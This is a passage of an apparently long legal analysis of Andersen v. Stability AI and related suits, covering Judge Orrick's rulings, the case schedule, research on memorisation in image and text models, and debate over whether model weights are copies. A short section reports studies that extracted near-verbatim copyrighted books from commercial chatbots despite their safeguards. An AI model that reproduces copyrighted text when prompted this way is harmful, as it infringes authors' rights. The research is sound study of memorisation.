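Runway accepted that the artists had stated a claim about the downloading of images for training. It asked Orrick to reject two further grounds, which its lawyers called the "Model Theory" and the "Distribution Theory". The artists replied that Orrick should not divide up a single claim at this stage. Stability had asked him in November 2023 to confine the infringement claim to training, and he had put off ruling on separate theories within it.

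Under their model theory, the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could reproduce protected expression from each of their registered works in LAION-5B in substantially similar form. They argued that the model was therefore a copy of those works under section 101, and also a derivative work because training had transformed the works into another form. Their distribution theory was that, if the model is a copy, Runway distributed the works by posting the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, websites where developers share software and models.

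Runway mainly objected that a statistical model "is not an image". The artists answered that a hard drive is not an image either, and Runway had accepted that downloading pictures to one can infringe. They added that a film remains the same work on celluloid, videotape or Blu-ray. They compared the weights file to a DVD or a videogame cartridge, which people also cannot read without a machine.

Orrick agreed with the artists that the form of storage did not defeat the claim. He wrote that both theories depend on whether the works are "contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion as distributed and operated". If the model contains them as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", they are fixed in a different medium from the original, which is "not an impediment to the claim at this juncture". He cited *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, for the point that a film is still a film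 on videotape or videodisc.

The reasoning fits the statutory definition of "copies". But the comparison with videotape assumes a fact the parties dispute. Playing a videotape of a film reproduces the film, while the artists have yet to prove that anyone can get a particular registered drawing out of the weights. Orrick wrote only that their works "may be" contained there.

He found that the artists had fixed the earlier complaint by adding facts about how training images remain in the model. He relied on Mostaque's remarks, the academic papers and the pictures generated from artists' names. Runway argued that the papers undercut the artists' account and asked him to consider three of them in full. He refused to use them to settle disputed facts at this stage.

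Runway also relied on Orrick's 2023 suggestion that the artists look for the copies in the public source code. Orrick held that the artists had answered it by alleging that parts of the models, including the weights files, are not open to public inspection. This is a poor reason, because the artists had given a web address where a Stable Diffusion weights file was available. Their better point was that downloading the file does not help, since a person cannot see images by looking at the numbers in it. They argued that the most direct way to find out what a model contains is to generate images with it.

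### Substantial similarity

Runway also objected that none of the pictures made with artists' names was substantially similar to a registered work. The artists repeated their argument, based on *Range Road*, that direct copying makes similarity irrelevant.

Orrick did not go that far, but in footnote 15 he called the defendants' "run of the mill" similarity cases "unhelpful". He read *Hanagami v. Epic Games* (2023), a dispute over a dance in the videogame *Fortnite*, as using similarity to infer copying, and *Narell v. Freeman* (1989), about a novelist who had borrowed from a history book, as requiring similarity for liability. The Ninth Circuit separated these two uses in *Skidmore*. Orrick thought neither helped here because the artists alleged that the developers had trained the models on the artists' works and that the models also "invoked" the works when running.

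That explanation covers copying in fact but not liability. A plaintiff who claims that the weights contain a drawing must show that they contain enough of its protected expression. The obvious way to do that is to compare the drawing with the model's output, which is much the same comparison as before.

Orrick treated part of the dispute as a question of fair use. He left for summary judgment whether the companies' use of the works, in the model's operation or its outputs, was "substantial enough" to qualify for that defence. This could help the artists, because the defendant must prove fair use.

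In footnote 16, however, Judge Orrick left open whether substantial similarity "remains a hurdle to specific theories", including any derivative-work theory. The answer depends partly on how the products operate and whether they can produce substantially similar pictures, by design or through "overtraining" on particular images. So the artists did not have to match outputs with registered works in their complaint, but they may still have to do so at summary judgment. In the same footnote, he distinguished *Kadrey v. Meta*, where another judge had rejected similar theories about a text model.

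The judge also put off deciding whether the artists must choose between arguing that Runway sold a product containing copies of their works and arguing that it violated their right to control distribution. Both arguments may describe the same act.

### Midjourney and the unregistered works

The artists had cleared up the confusion about Midjourney by alleging both that it had trained its own models on the LAION datasets and that its product incorporated Stable Diffusion. Midjourney objected that they had not named the individual registered works it had trained on. Orrick extended his earlier ruling for Andersen and held that the size of the datasets and the nature of the products made that detail unnecessary.

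Midjourney then challenged the artists' copyright registrations. Some of Andersen's and Kaye's registrations covered compilations, and Midjourney argued that these protect only the new material in each compilation, which the artists had not identified. Two of Brom's three registrations covered only text. Orrick noted that each artist suing for infringement had at least one registration that was valid on its face, which was enough for the claims to proceed.

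Judge Orrick agreed that the artists could not win damages for unregistered pictures, but he held that those pictures still counted as evidence. The artists did not rely on any of McKernan's paintings as registered works, for example. But if a user types McKernan's name and gets something close to one of those paintings, the result suggests that Midjourney trained on the pictures in LAION and that its model kept something from them. Andersen's registered comics were in the same datasets, so the result suggests the same about her comics.

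The inference that a model was trained on a picture is stronger than the inference that it retained the picture. A company that downloads a dataset probably downloads most of it, whereas a model can memorise one picture and not the next. Midjourney argued that the pictures in the exhibits might reflect unregistered works or elements that copyright does not protect. Orrick answered that the artists were not offering the exhibits as proof of infringement, only to help the claims "cross the plausibility threshold".

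In a footnote, the judge let the model and distribution theories proceed against Midjourney as well, for the reasons he had given for Runway. He did not explain what Midjourney distributes. Its customers use the generator through Discord, a chat service, which leaves the same gap he had found in the 2023 claim against DeviantArt.

Two claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also survived. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of some 4,700 artists whose styles the product could produce, including five of the plaintiffs. They alleged that the list and a gallery of users' pictures falsely implied their endorsement. They also claimed that Midjourney profited from imitations of their "trade dress", a distinctive look by which buyers recognize a product's source. Orrick acknowledged a treatise's statement that courts have almost always refused trademark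 protection for an artist's style, but he wanted a full record before deciding.

### DeviantArt, with no outputs of its own

DeviantArt had not trained any model. The artists alleged that it copied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and built it into DreamUp, but they did not show any images from DreamUp. DeviantArt argued that if this was infringement, then the millions of people who had downloaded the same software had also infringed.

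The claim survived on evidence about related models. Carlini and colleagues had extracted training images from version 1.4. Its training was also very similar to that of version 1.5, for which the artists had shown Runway's outputs. Orrick accepted that the differences between versions might turn out to matter legally, but the allegations about their common training and operation were enough at this stage.

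DeviantArt asked Judge Orrick to consider how few images the Carlini team had recovered, even though the team had concentrated on pictures that appeared many times in the training data. It argued that the model was therefore very unlikely to reproduce anything by these artists. Orrick declined to weigh the study's method or sample size because the artists disputed what followed from them. As a result, the artists could rely on the paper's main conclusion, but DeviantArt could not use its numbers to rebut them. This follows from the pleading standard, so the ruling gives little indication of how strong the evidence is.

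He also refused to find fair use as a matter of law, because the defence depends on how DreamUp actually uses the artists' works. He dismissed the contract claim with prejudice because nothing in DeviantArt's terms of service stopped it from using a model that other companies had trained partly on its members' pictures.

### Stability and inducement

Stability did not contest the claim about its own copying, which had survived in 2023. It moved to dismiss a new claim that it had induced others to infringe by giving Stable Diffusion away. In the leading case on inducement, *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005), which concerned file-sharing software, the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product in order to promote infringement. The plaintiff needs evidence of that purpose, such as "clear expression or other affirmative steps".

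The artists' claim could rest on either of two theories. Under the first, the model is itself a copy of their works, so everyone who downloads it makes another copy, whatever they do with it afterwards. Under the second, the infringement lies in the pictures that users generate. Stability said the first theory merely repackaged the claim that it had distributed the works itself. Orrick thought the right classification depended on how Stable Diffusion works and how others use it, and he left any overlap for summary judgment.

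Stability responded to the second version by arguing that one loose remark by its chief executive did not show an intention to promote infringement, and that Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses. *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the video recorder case, was a strong precedent for Stability. As the Court later explained in *Grokster*, a judge may not presume that a company intends to cause infringement solely because it sells a product that has lawful uses but that people sometimes use to infringe.

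Orrick distinguished *Sony* because the artists alleged more than occasional misuse. They claimed that Stability built Stable Diffusion largely on copyrighted works and that running it "necessarily invokes copies or protected elements of those works". He found it plausible that users infringe simply by running the model, and that Stability created it "to facilitate that infringement by design". He cited Mostaque's comment and the research showing that models sometimes output their training images. Stability called such outputs a glitch, and Orrick left that dispute for later.

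The distinction from *Sony* depends heavily on the model theory. A video recorder is sold with no films in it, but if Stable Diffusion's weights contain the artists' works, a person infringes by installing it, and its lawful uses matter much less. Without those copies, the case involves a product with many lawful uses and a chief executive who boasted about compression, which is closer to *Sony* than the order suggests. The Supreme Court has since returned to secondary liability in *Cox v. Sony*.

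Runway added that the artists had quoted only Stability's executives on this point. Orrick inferred that Runway knew how the product used the training images, because it had helped develop the model. He found this knowledge and Runway's distribution of the model sufficient for the inducement claim.

### How much the order decided about the model

Orrick wrote two footnotes on the model theory that seem hard to reconcile at first. In footnote 8, he wrote that he had dismissed the derivative-work claim in 2023 largely because the artists' allegations were ambiguous and lacked facts. He had allowed them to replead the compressed-copies theory about the fully trained product, and he found that they "have plausibly done so". In footnote 26, he wrote that he "need not separately reach" whether they could assert derivative infringement based on the use of the model itself, and noted that he and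 other judges had questioned that theory.

Judge Orrick seems to have treated "copy" and "derivative work" as separate grounds for infringement. He found it plausible that Stable Diffusion contains copies of the artists' works, which involves the reproduction right. He did not decide whether a model that contains something less than copies could infringe as a work "based upon" the artists' works.

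Commentators disagree about how firmly Orrick decided even the first point. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024), from a law firm that does not represent any of the parties, treats it as a holding that the artists had sufficiently alleged that the model contains their works. JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI* reads the ruling more narrowly: the unchallenged training theory was enough to keep the infringement claim alive, so the court did not need to address the others. Orrick's words support the narrower reading for Runway, since he wrote that he "need not address the other theories" before discussing them.

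The narrower reading does not explain the ruling on DeviantArt, because the artists had no training theory against it. They alleged that it infringed by copying the finished model, and that claim fails unless the model plausibly contains their works. Orrick therefore had to accept that it plausibly did in order to deny DeviantArt's motion.

Butterick, the artists' co-counsel, was fairly restrained about the ruling, writing in *The end of the beginning* that it "only means we get to start". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss*, published the day of the order, called it "a very big win" for the artists but stressed that Orrick had assumed their allegations to be true. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman listed the trained model among the things that may infringe after the order, but noted that the pleading standard is low and that the judge had not reached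 the merits of fair use.

In their motions, the defendants argued that a statistical model is not an image, that the research shows very little memorisation, and that nobody has produced a matching picture. Cleary Gottlieb's sceptical memo on the October 2023 order remains a useful statement of the defence view. The firm represents Midjourney and disclosed this in the memo.

### Copyright notices and the need for an identical copy

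The artists lost their claims about copyright management information, which means details such as an author's name, a signature or a watermark. Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids people to provide false copyright management information, or to remove the real information, when they know or intend that this will help infringement.

The claim about false information concerned Stability's licence for its models, in which the company asserts copyright in them. The artists said that because the models contained their works, Stability was claiming copyright in those works too. Orrick found it implausible that anyone would read a generic software licence as a statement about who owns the pictures in a training dataset.

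The removal claim was harder. The artists alleged that training strips out signatures, watermarks and captions, and this time they identified the marks on their own works. Stability relied on *Doe v. GitHub* (January 2024), a recent ruling by Judge Jon Tigar of the same court in a suit by programmers over Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code. Tigar held that a removal claim requires an identical copy of the work without its identifying information, so leaving the author's name off a different work does not count as removal.

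A federal court in Texas had rejected that rule in *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (2023) because it found no such requirement in the statute. Orrick called the question unsettled and followed Tigar. The claim failed because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their own works. Orrick added that the researchers' identical images supported the infringement claims but not this one, because none of them was by a plaintiff.

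The artists thus had to meet a stricter test for a missing signature than for the alleged copying of the whole picture. The rule also fits their theory awkwardly because it considers only outputs, while they said the removal happened during training, when the companies were working with complete copies of the pictures.

Tigar later certified the question for immediate appeal, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear it. The answer probably matters less to these artists than to other plaintiffs, because the artists have since voluntarily dismissed their section 1202 claims.

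Orrick also dismissed the unjust enrichment claims because the Copyright Act displaces state claims that merely repeat a copyright claim, but he gave the artists one more chance to amend. The artists had argued that the companies were exploiting their "artistic personas", but the complaint referred only to the use of their works.

### The case since August 2024

The ruling opened discovery. The artists filed another amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to the timeline in The Fashion Law's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. They had relied on the LAION datasets to avoid listing individual works, and in June 2025 that choice limited what they could get in discovery. They asked for all of Midjourney's training data, but a magistrate judge of the Northern District of California held that only the LAION data was relevant, because the complaint alleged copying only from there.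 The artists had wanted the other data partly to answer a fair use defence, and the judge left room for them to ask again if they could explain concretely how its contents would help.

By January 2026 eight artists remained in the case; McKernan and Southworth were no longer part of it. Saveri, Botwinick, Kamdar and colleagues' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) describes the state of the evidence. Runway had handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data. Stability had given access to about 100 terabytes, in more than 260,000 objects, and the artists complained that it would not supply the guide it used to navigate them. Stability replied that it had produced the data as it normally keeps it, and that a guide was a new request. DeviantArt said it had no LAION training data. Runway and Midjourney had made source code available for inspection.

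The artists asked for leave to file a third amended complaint, with evidence, obtained in discovery, of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. They also wanted more time, partly because, they said, it was hard to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. The defendants blamed the artists for the delay.

Orrick moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment in February 2026 and again on 28 September, when he granted the artists' request over Stability's opposition. It is now set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Class certification will determine whether the artists can sue on behalf of everyone whose work the companies used. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the experts will finish exchanging reports in March 2027. Both sides must file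 their motions by 17 June 2027.

In January the parties expected a jury trial to begin on 5 April 2027, but the case no longer has a trial date. Orrick wrote in the September order that he did "not expect to grant any further continuances", and on 6 October he denied a joint request for more time on written questions about the basis of each side's claims.

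## What experiments and scholars say about copies inside models

Orrick found it plausible that Stable Diffusion's weights contain the artists' works. To prove it, the artists must show what the trained model retained from particular pictures and persuade a court that this material is a "copy" under the Copyright Act. Experiments bear mainly on the first point. Legal scholars disagree about the second, often while accepting the same experimental results.

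### What the size of the file rules out

The defendants argued in 2023 that five billion images could not fit inside a working program. Stability's chief executive had described the model as a two-gigabyte file, which is two billion bytes, so the calculation is short:

2,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000,000,000 images = 0.4 bytes per image

A byte is eight bits, so each image gets 3.2 bits, enough to distinguish about nine possibilities. Those bits might record whether a picture is a portrait or a landscape, but they could not store a drawing.

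The developers probably trained the model on only part of the dataset. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), the study on which the artists later relied, puts the number at 160 million pictures. This raises the average to 12.5 bytes of the file per picture, about two words of text, while even the shrunken version of one picture has 16,384 numbers. The defendants are right that the file cannot hold every training image, and the artists' original allegation that the products could output a copy of any training image cannot be correct.

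But the calculation wrongly assumes that training divides the file equally among the images. If the weights retained 1,000 pictures at the shrunken size, with one byte for each number, those pictures would take up about 16 million bytes, less than one per cent of the file, leaving the rest for general patterns.

Models are most likely to memorize pictures that are duplicated in their training data. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, so a picture that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that appears once. Duplicates are common in data scraped from the web, where the same publicity photograph may appear on hundreds of pages. Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion are near-duplicates.

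### The Carlini study

Lawyers and judges call the work of Nasr and colleagues "the Carlini study", after Nicholas Carlini, one of its three equal lead authors. The team studied whether image generators endanger the privacy of people whose pictures are in the training data. They focused on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because its training images are public, so they could check for matches.

Testing every picture would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates and selected the 350,000 most-duplicated images. They used each image's caption as a prompt 500 times, with different random starting noise each time, and generated 175 million pictures.

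They then had to separate copies from new compositions. A model that composes something new should produce different pictures from different noise, so when at least ten of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical, the researchers treated those pictures as probably memorised and compared them with the training images. By a strict measure of pixel difference, the model had reproduced 94 training images. The researchers found another 15 by eye, for a total of 109.

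The closest matches are unlikely to be coincidences. On the team's scale, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum, the published examples differ from the originals by less than 0.05. By comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. About a third of the 109 originals came with an explicit copyright notice restricting their use, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 did retain copyrighted pictures. But few of the originals resemble the artists' work. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58%, products for sale 17%, logos and posters 14%, and other art and graphics about a tenth.

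In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) says one defence filing misread the study by stressing that only 109 of 175 million generated images, or about one in 1.6 million, were duplicates or near-duplicates. He calls that comparison "just wrong" because the team ran each of 350,000 tests 500 times, so the rate per test is about one in 3,200. DeviantArt used this fairer figure in *Andersen*, but Orrick declined to weigh it at the pleading stage. Getty Images accurately cited the study in its own lawsuit as evidence that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces training images. Carlini doubts that this helps Getty much, because the team found no Getty pictures.

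Carlini considers even the figure of one in 3,200 a poor guide for copyright cases. The team was looking for private information and counted only what it could prove, so the figure is a lower bound. A search for artworks might have found a much higher rate, but the team did not run one.

The figure of one in 3,200 is too low as a count of everything the model retains, because the researchers tested a small share of the training images and counted only near-copies of whole pictures. It is probably too high as an estimate of the chance that the model retained an ordinary picture, because they tested the pictures they were most likely to recover. When they tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the training data instead, they recovered none.

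Results also differ between models. The team ran the same test on Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many weights, and recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images. They also recovered three of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in the training data. The Imagen result suggests that memorisation does not always require heavy duplication, which Webster described as apparently necessary but not sufficient.

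Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, applies the Carlini team's method to small test models trained with and without near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of potentially memorised images about fivefold. This bears on Stability's disputed claim that memorisation is a glitch, because a developer who knows that removing duplicates reduces memorisation and doesn't do it has made a choice.

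### Books inside language models

The most detailed recent measurements concern language models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that Meta, among others, used for training.

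A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book. They gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second once the first is in place, and so on. Their product, p, is tiny unless every probability is close to 100%. Even if each is 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which is about one word-for-word reproduction in a thousand attempts. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

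Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. A defendant could cite the 0.6% figure as proof that memorisation is rare. Cooper and colleagues contrasted *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta. The table gives the share of each book that falls within passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

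| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The developers had trained all three models on Books3, which contains both novels. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

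The measured share of a book that a model has memorised can also depend on the test. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* by the standard measure, but the share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers gave the model 800 tokens of the book at a time instead of 50.

Commercial chatbots add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright. The researchers supplied a short opening from each book and measured how much of the rest the chatbot generated, counting only nearly verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed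 between chatbots, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

These results come from favourable cases, because the team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Even so, most runs on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, and the team recovered nothing of Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War* from any of the four models. Recovering little of a book does not prove that the weights lack it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, which does not show whether its weights contain the later chapters. A plaintiff who can test only the finished product may therefore miss copies that an inspection of the weights would reveal.

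Researchers can also mistake predictable text for memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used text outside a model's training data as a baseline, since the model cannot have memorised it. With continuations of only ten tokens, OLMo 2 32B reproduced Wikipedia passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from within it, so short matches are weak evidence of memorisation.

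The same comparison can reveal memorisation that nobody would ever see in an output. For Llama 3.1 70B and some books, the baseline was so low that a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ could still count as memorised. At a billion continuations per second, generating that passage would take about 30 billion years on average. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore uses "extractable memorization" only for passages that are both memorised and almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. The difference matters in law because an object is a copy under section 101 only if people can perceive or reproduce the work from it.

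### Whether memorised works are copies

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the leading argument that a model can be a copy of its training data. It defines a model as having memorised a specific piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The paper argues that such a model is a "copy" of the piece in the statutory sense, because someone can reproduce the work from the weights with the aid of a machine.

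Their main opponents hold that copying happens only when a user prompts the model. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if you measure it in the right units and translate the result. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that training made some outputs far more likely than others, and that the memorisation was complete before any user typed a prompt. The point is sound, because the person who chooses the toothpick's units supplies the whole article, whereas the researchers in the *Harry Potter* test supplied only a few words and the model produced the book.

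Cooper and Grimmelmann do not claim that such copies infringe, and they take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases.

While preparing its May 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office heard conflicting views on whether models contain copies. Google said that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. Others pointed to nearly verbatim outputs. The Office drew on Cooper and Grimmelmann to reconcile these positions, reasoning that the patterns a model learns range from abstract to specific, and that a sufficiently specific pattern is the memorised text itself. It cited an experiment with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. These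 probabilities are statistical relationships, as OpenAI said, but they also encode the sentence.

The Office concluded that weights involve the reproduction or adaptation right only if the model has kept a substantial amount of a work's protectable expression. The law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* notes that the Office compared weights to other files that "encode or compress content", which can be copies without being directly perceivable. If weights do contain copies, anyone who later copies the weights could infringe, even if they had no part in the training, according to a passage highlighted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025). The artists' allegations put DeviantArt in this position.

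The Office cited Orrick's ruling on DeviantArt with approval. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that evidence in *Andersen* had sufficiently shown that protected material remained in the model. This overstates the ruling, because Orrick had only allegations before him. The Office also relied on Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay, so its agreement with them is not independent support for their argument. A Munich court has since taken a similar view of memorised song lyrics.

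The fullest reply is *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers in Israel. They accept that a model's weights encode information about its training data but deny that this makes the model a copy. They argue that courts have looked at whether people can retrieve the work. Ordinary software can open a PDF and reproduce it exactly, but an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key is arguably not a copy, even though it contains the same information.

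Some scholars regard extraction tests as more like forensic recovery than like opening a file. A researcher who supplies half of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain the other half starts with a good deal of prior knowledge. They compare this to scientists reconstructing pictures a person has seen from brain scans, using software trained on other images, which leads nobody to conclude that the brain holds a copy. They also think the user's choice of prompt and effort matter in deciding who did the copying.

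The strength of this reply depends on the work. It is persuasive for a passage that would take billions of years to appear, and it has some force where the tester must supply long extracts and try a thousand times. It is weak for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, where a few words and about 100 lines of standard code produced the book, and for some images in the Carlini study. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, was enough to produce a nearly identical version of one photograph of her. The user's role may decide who is responsible for an output, but it does not settle what the weights held beforehand.

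Haviv and colleagues summarise scholars' objections on other grounds. Oren Bracha argues that the focus on memorisation concerns the physical side of copying rather than the expression that copyright protects. Sag, Craig and others would exclude "non-expressive" uses, in which a machine processes a work and nobody reads or views it. Both arguments are largely about what copyright ought to cover. Section 101 contains no exception for copies that only machines read, so in a US court the argument about non-expressive uses probably fits better under fair use.

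Cooper and colleagues think that fair use might be decided differently for the model than for the training files. A developer has a strong case for fair use if it keeps the weights private and the model produces only non-infringing outputs. A company that publishes the weights, as Stability and Runway did, distributes the model, which may itself be a copy. They note that if Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded one million times, which is a conservative guess, it might represent a million distributions of *Harry Potter*. They see no good policy reason to treat published models more harshly than private ones, and suggest that legislators may want to intervene.

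### Evidence about one work and claims about another

Copyright protects each work separately, so proof that Llama 3.1 70B memorised *Harry Potter* does not help Kadrey's claim over *Sandman Slim*, which was less than 0.4% memorised in every model tested. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but Cooper and colleagues found that the extent of memorisation varied across his books.

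In *Doe v. GitHub*, the programmers cited another study by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that larger language models memorise more. The court was unpersuaded, partly because the study "does not concern Plaintiffs' works". Carlini agrees with that reading and advises lawyers to collect their own evidence.

The *Andersen* artists have the same problem. Even if all 84 registered pictures that their lawyers counted in LAION-5B were among the most-duplicated images, the Carlini team's rate of one in 3,200 would imply roughly a 3% chance of finding any near-copies. A more thorough search could have a better chance, especially for a comic strip that many websites have reposted, but based on the general study alone, the artists have little reason to expect a match.

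The study's test is also narrower than copyright law in that it counts only copies of specific images. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable portrait, which they did not count because it matched no particular photograph. That was sensible for their purpose. But weights that reliably produce Andersen's striped-shirted heroine in new poses might contain a protected character without containing any one strip, and the published extraction rates do not help assess such a claim.

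The artists could enter a particular picture's LAION caption into a published version of Stable Diffusion many times and look for repeated near-copies. They could then enter the same caption into a model that was not trained on the picture, to rule out resemblance that comes from the caption alone. The weights and captions are available, but the artists would have to repeat the test for each picture.

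This is a particular difficulty for a class action, whose plaintiffs must show that members' claims share common questions. Cooper and colleagues consider class actions ill-suited to claims about memorisation because memorisation varies by work and by model. The paper discloses that one of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright litigation, but the variation in their data supports the point. In *Andersen*, the artists can probably prove much of the training theory for the whole class at once by showing that the companies downloaded the LAION images. They would have to prove the model theory picture by picture, unless they can persuade Orrick that some feature of the weights is common to all the pictures.

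## Kadrey, Tremblay, Databricks and NVIDIA: text models without matching outputs

The artists' claims about the model in *Andersen* survived partly because they showed pictures that the generators had made from prompts using their names. Authors who sued the makers of language models in 2023 brought much the same claims without showing any text that matched their books. Within four months of Orrick's first order, two other judges of the Northern District of California had rejected those claims. The simpler claim, that a developer copied books to train a model, has done much better, and rulings since 2025 show how specifically an author has to plead it.

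### Why Judge Chhabria called the model claim "nonsensical"

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta over LLaMA, its family of language models. They had a good basis for the training theory because Meta had disclosed where the books in LLaMA's training data came from. Some came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of about 70,000 out-of-copyright books, and the rest from Books3, part of a public dataset called The Pile. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan note in *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case*, a memo for the law firm Skadden, that the plaintiffs relied on other sources to show that Books3 contained their works. The plaintiffs' law firm also filed *Andersen*.

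Meta did not challenge the training claim. It moved to dismiss all the other claims, and Judge Vince Chhabria granted the motion on 20 November 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023).

The authors alleged that the LLaMA models were "themselves infringing derivative works" because they "cannot function without the expressive information extracted" from the books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical." He saw no way to understand LLaMA as a recasting or adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books, as the statutory definition of a derivative work requires.

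The authors alleged that LLaMA needed their books, but the definition of a derivative work concerns the later work itself. An unlicensed translation of a novel infringes because it contains the same scenes and characters in another language. The authors pointed to nothing in LLaMA that anyone could recognise as Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in another form.

Chhabria's word "nonsensical" was stronger than his ruling needed. He was ruling on a derivative-work claim, which involves the adaptation right. He did not decide whether weights that can reproduce a book are a copy of it under section 101, and the plaintiffs had alleged no facts about what LLaMA could reproduce. Later measurements by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that J. K. Rowling could have alleged such facts about the largest of the first LLaMA models, but Kadrey could not.

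### Outputs and a fuller reading of Range Road

The plaintiffs also claimed that every output of LLaMA was an infringing derivative work, and that Meta was vicariously liable for each one because users type the prompts. Chhabria found that the complaint did not describe the contents of any output, let alone one that adapted the plaintiffs' books. Without a plausible allegation of an infringing output, the vicarious claim failed too.

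Like the artists, the authors answered that they did not need to allege similarity because Meta had copied their books whole during training. They too relied on *Range Road*, the restaurant case. Chhabria explained more fully than Orrick why the Ninth Circuit did not need to compare the works in that case. The music companies had evidence that the songs performed were theirs, and the restaurant's owners offered nothing to contradict it.

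He added that if the owners had offered evidence that the songs played in the restaurant differed meaningfully from the protected ones, the case would have gone to trial, and the companies would have had to prove substantial similarity there. On this reading, *Range Road* did not exempt any kind of copying from that requirement. The companies met it because no one disputed that the songs played were theirs.

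An author suing over LLaMA's output can allege that the model generates actual copies of the book, or that its outputs are similar enough to the book to infringe. Chhabria held that the plaintiffs must allege one or the other in the complaint because they would eventually have to prove it. Orrick had not gone that far in October 2023, when he was "not convinced" that the artists could proceed without alleging something like substantial similarity.

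*Range Road* does fit the training theory, so the precedent helps authors with a claim that Meta had not even challenged.

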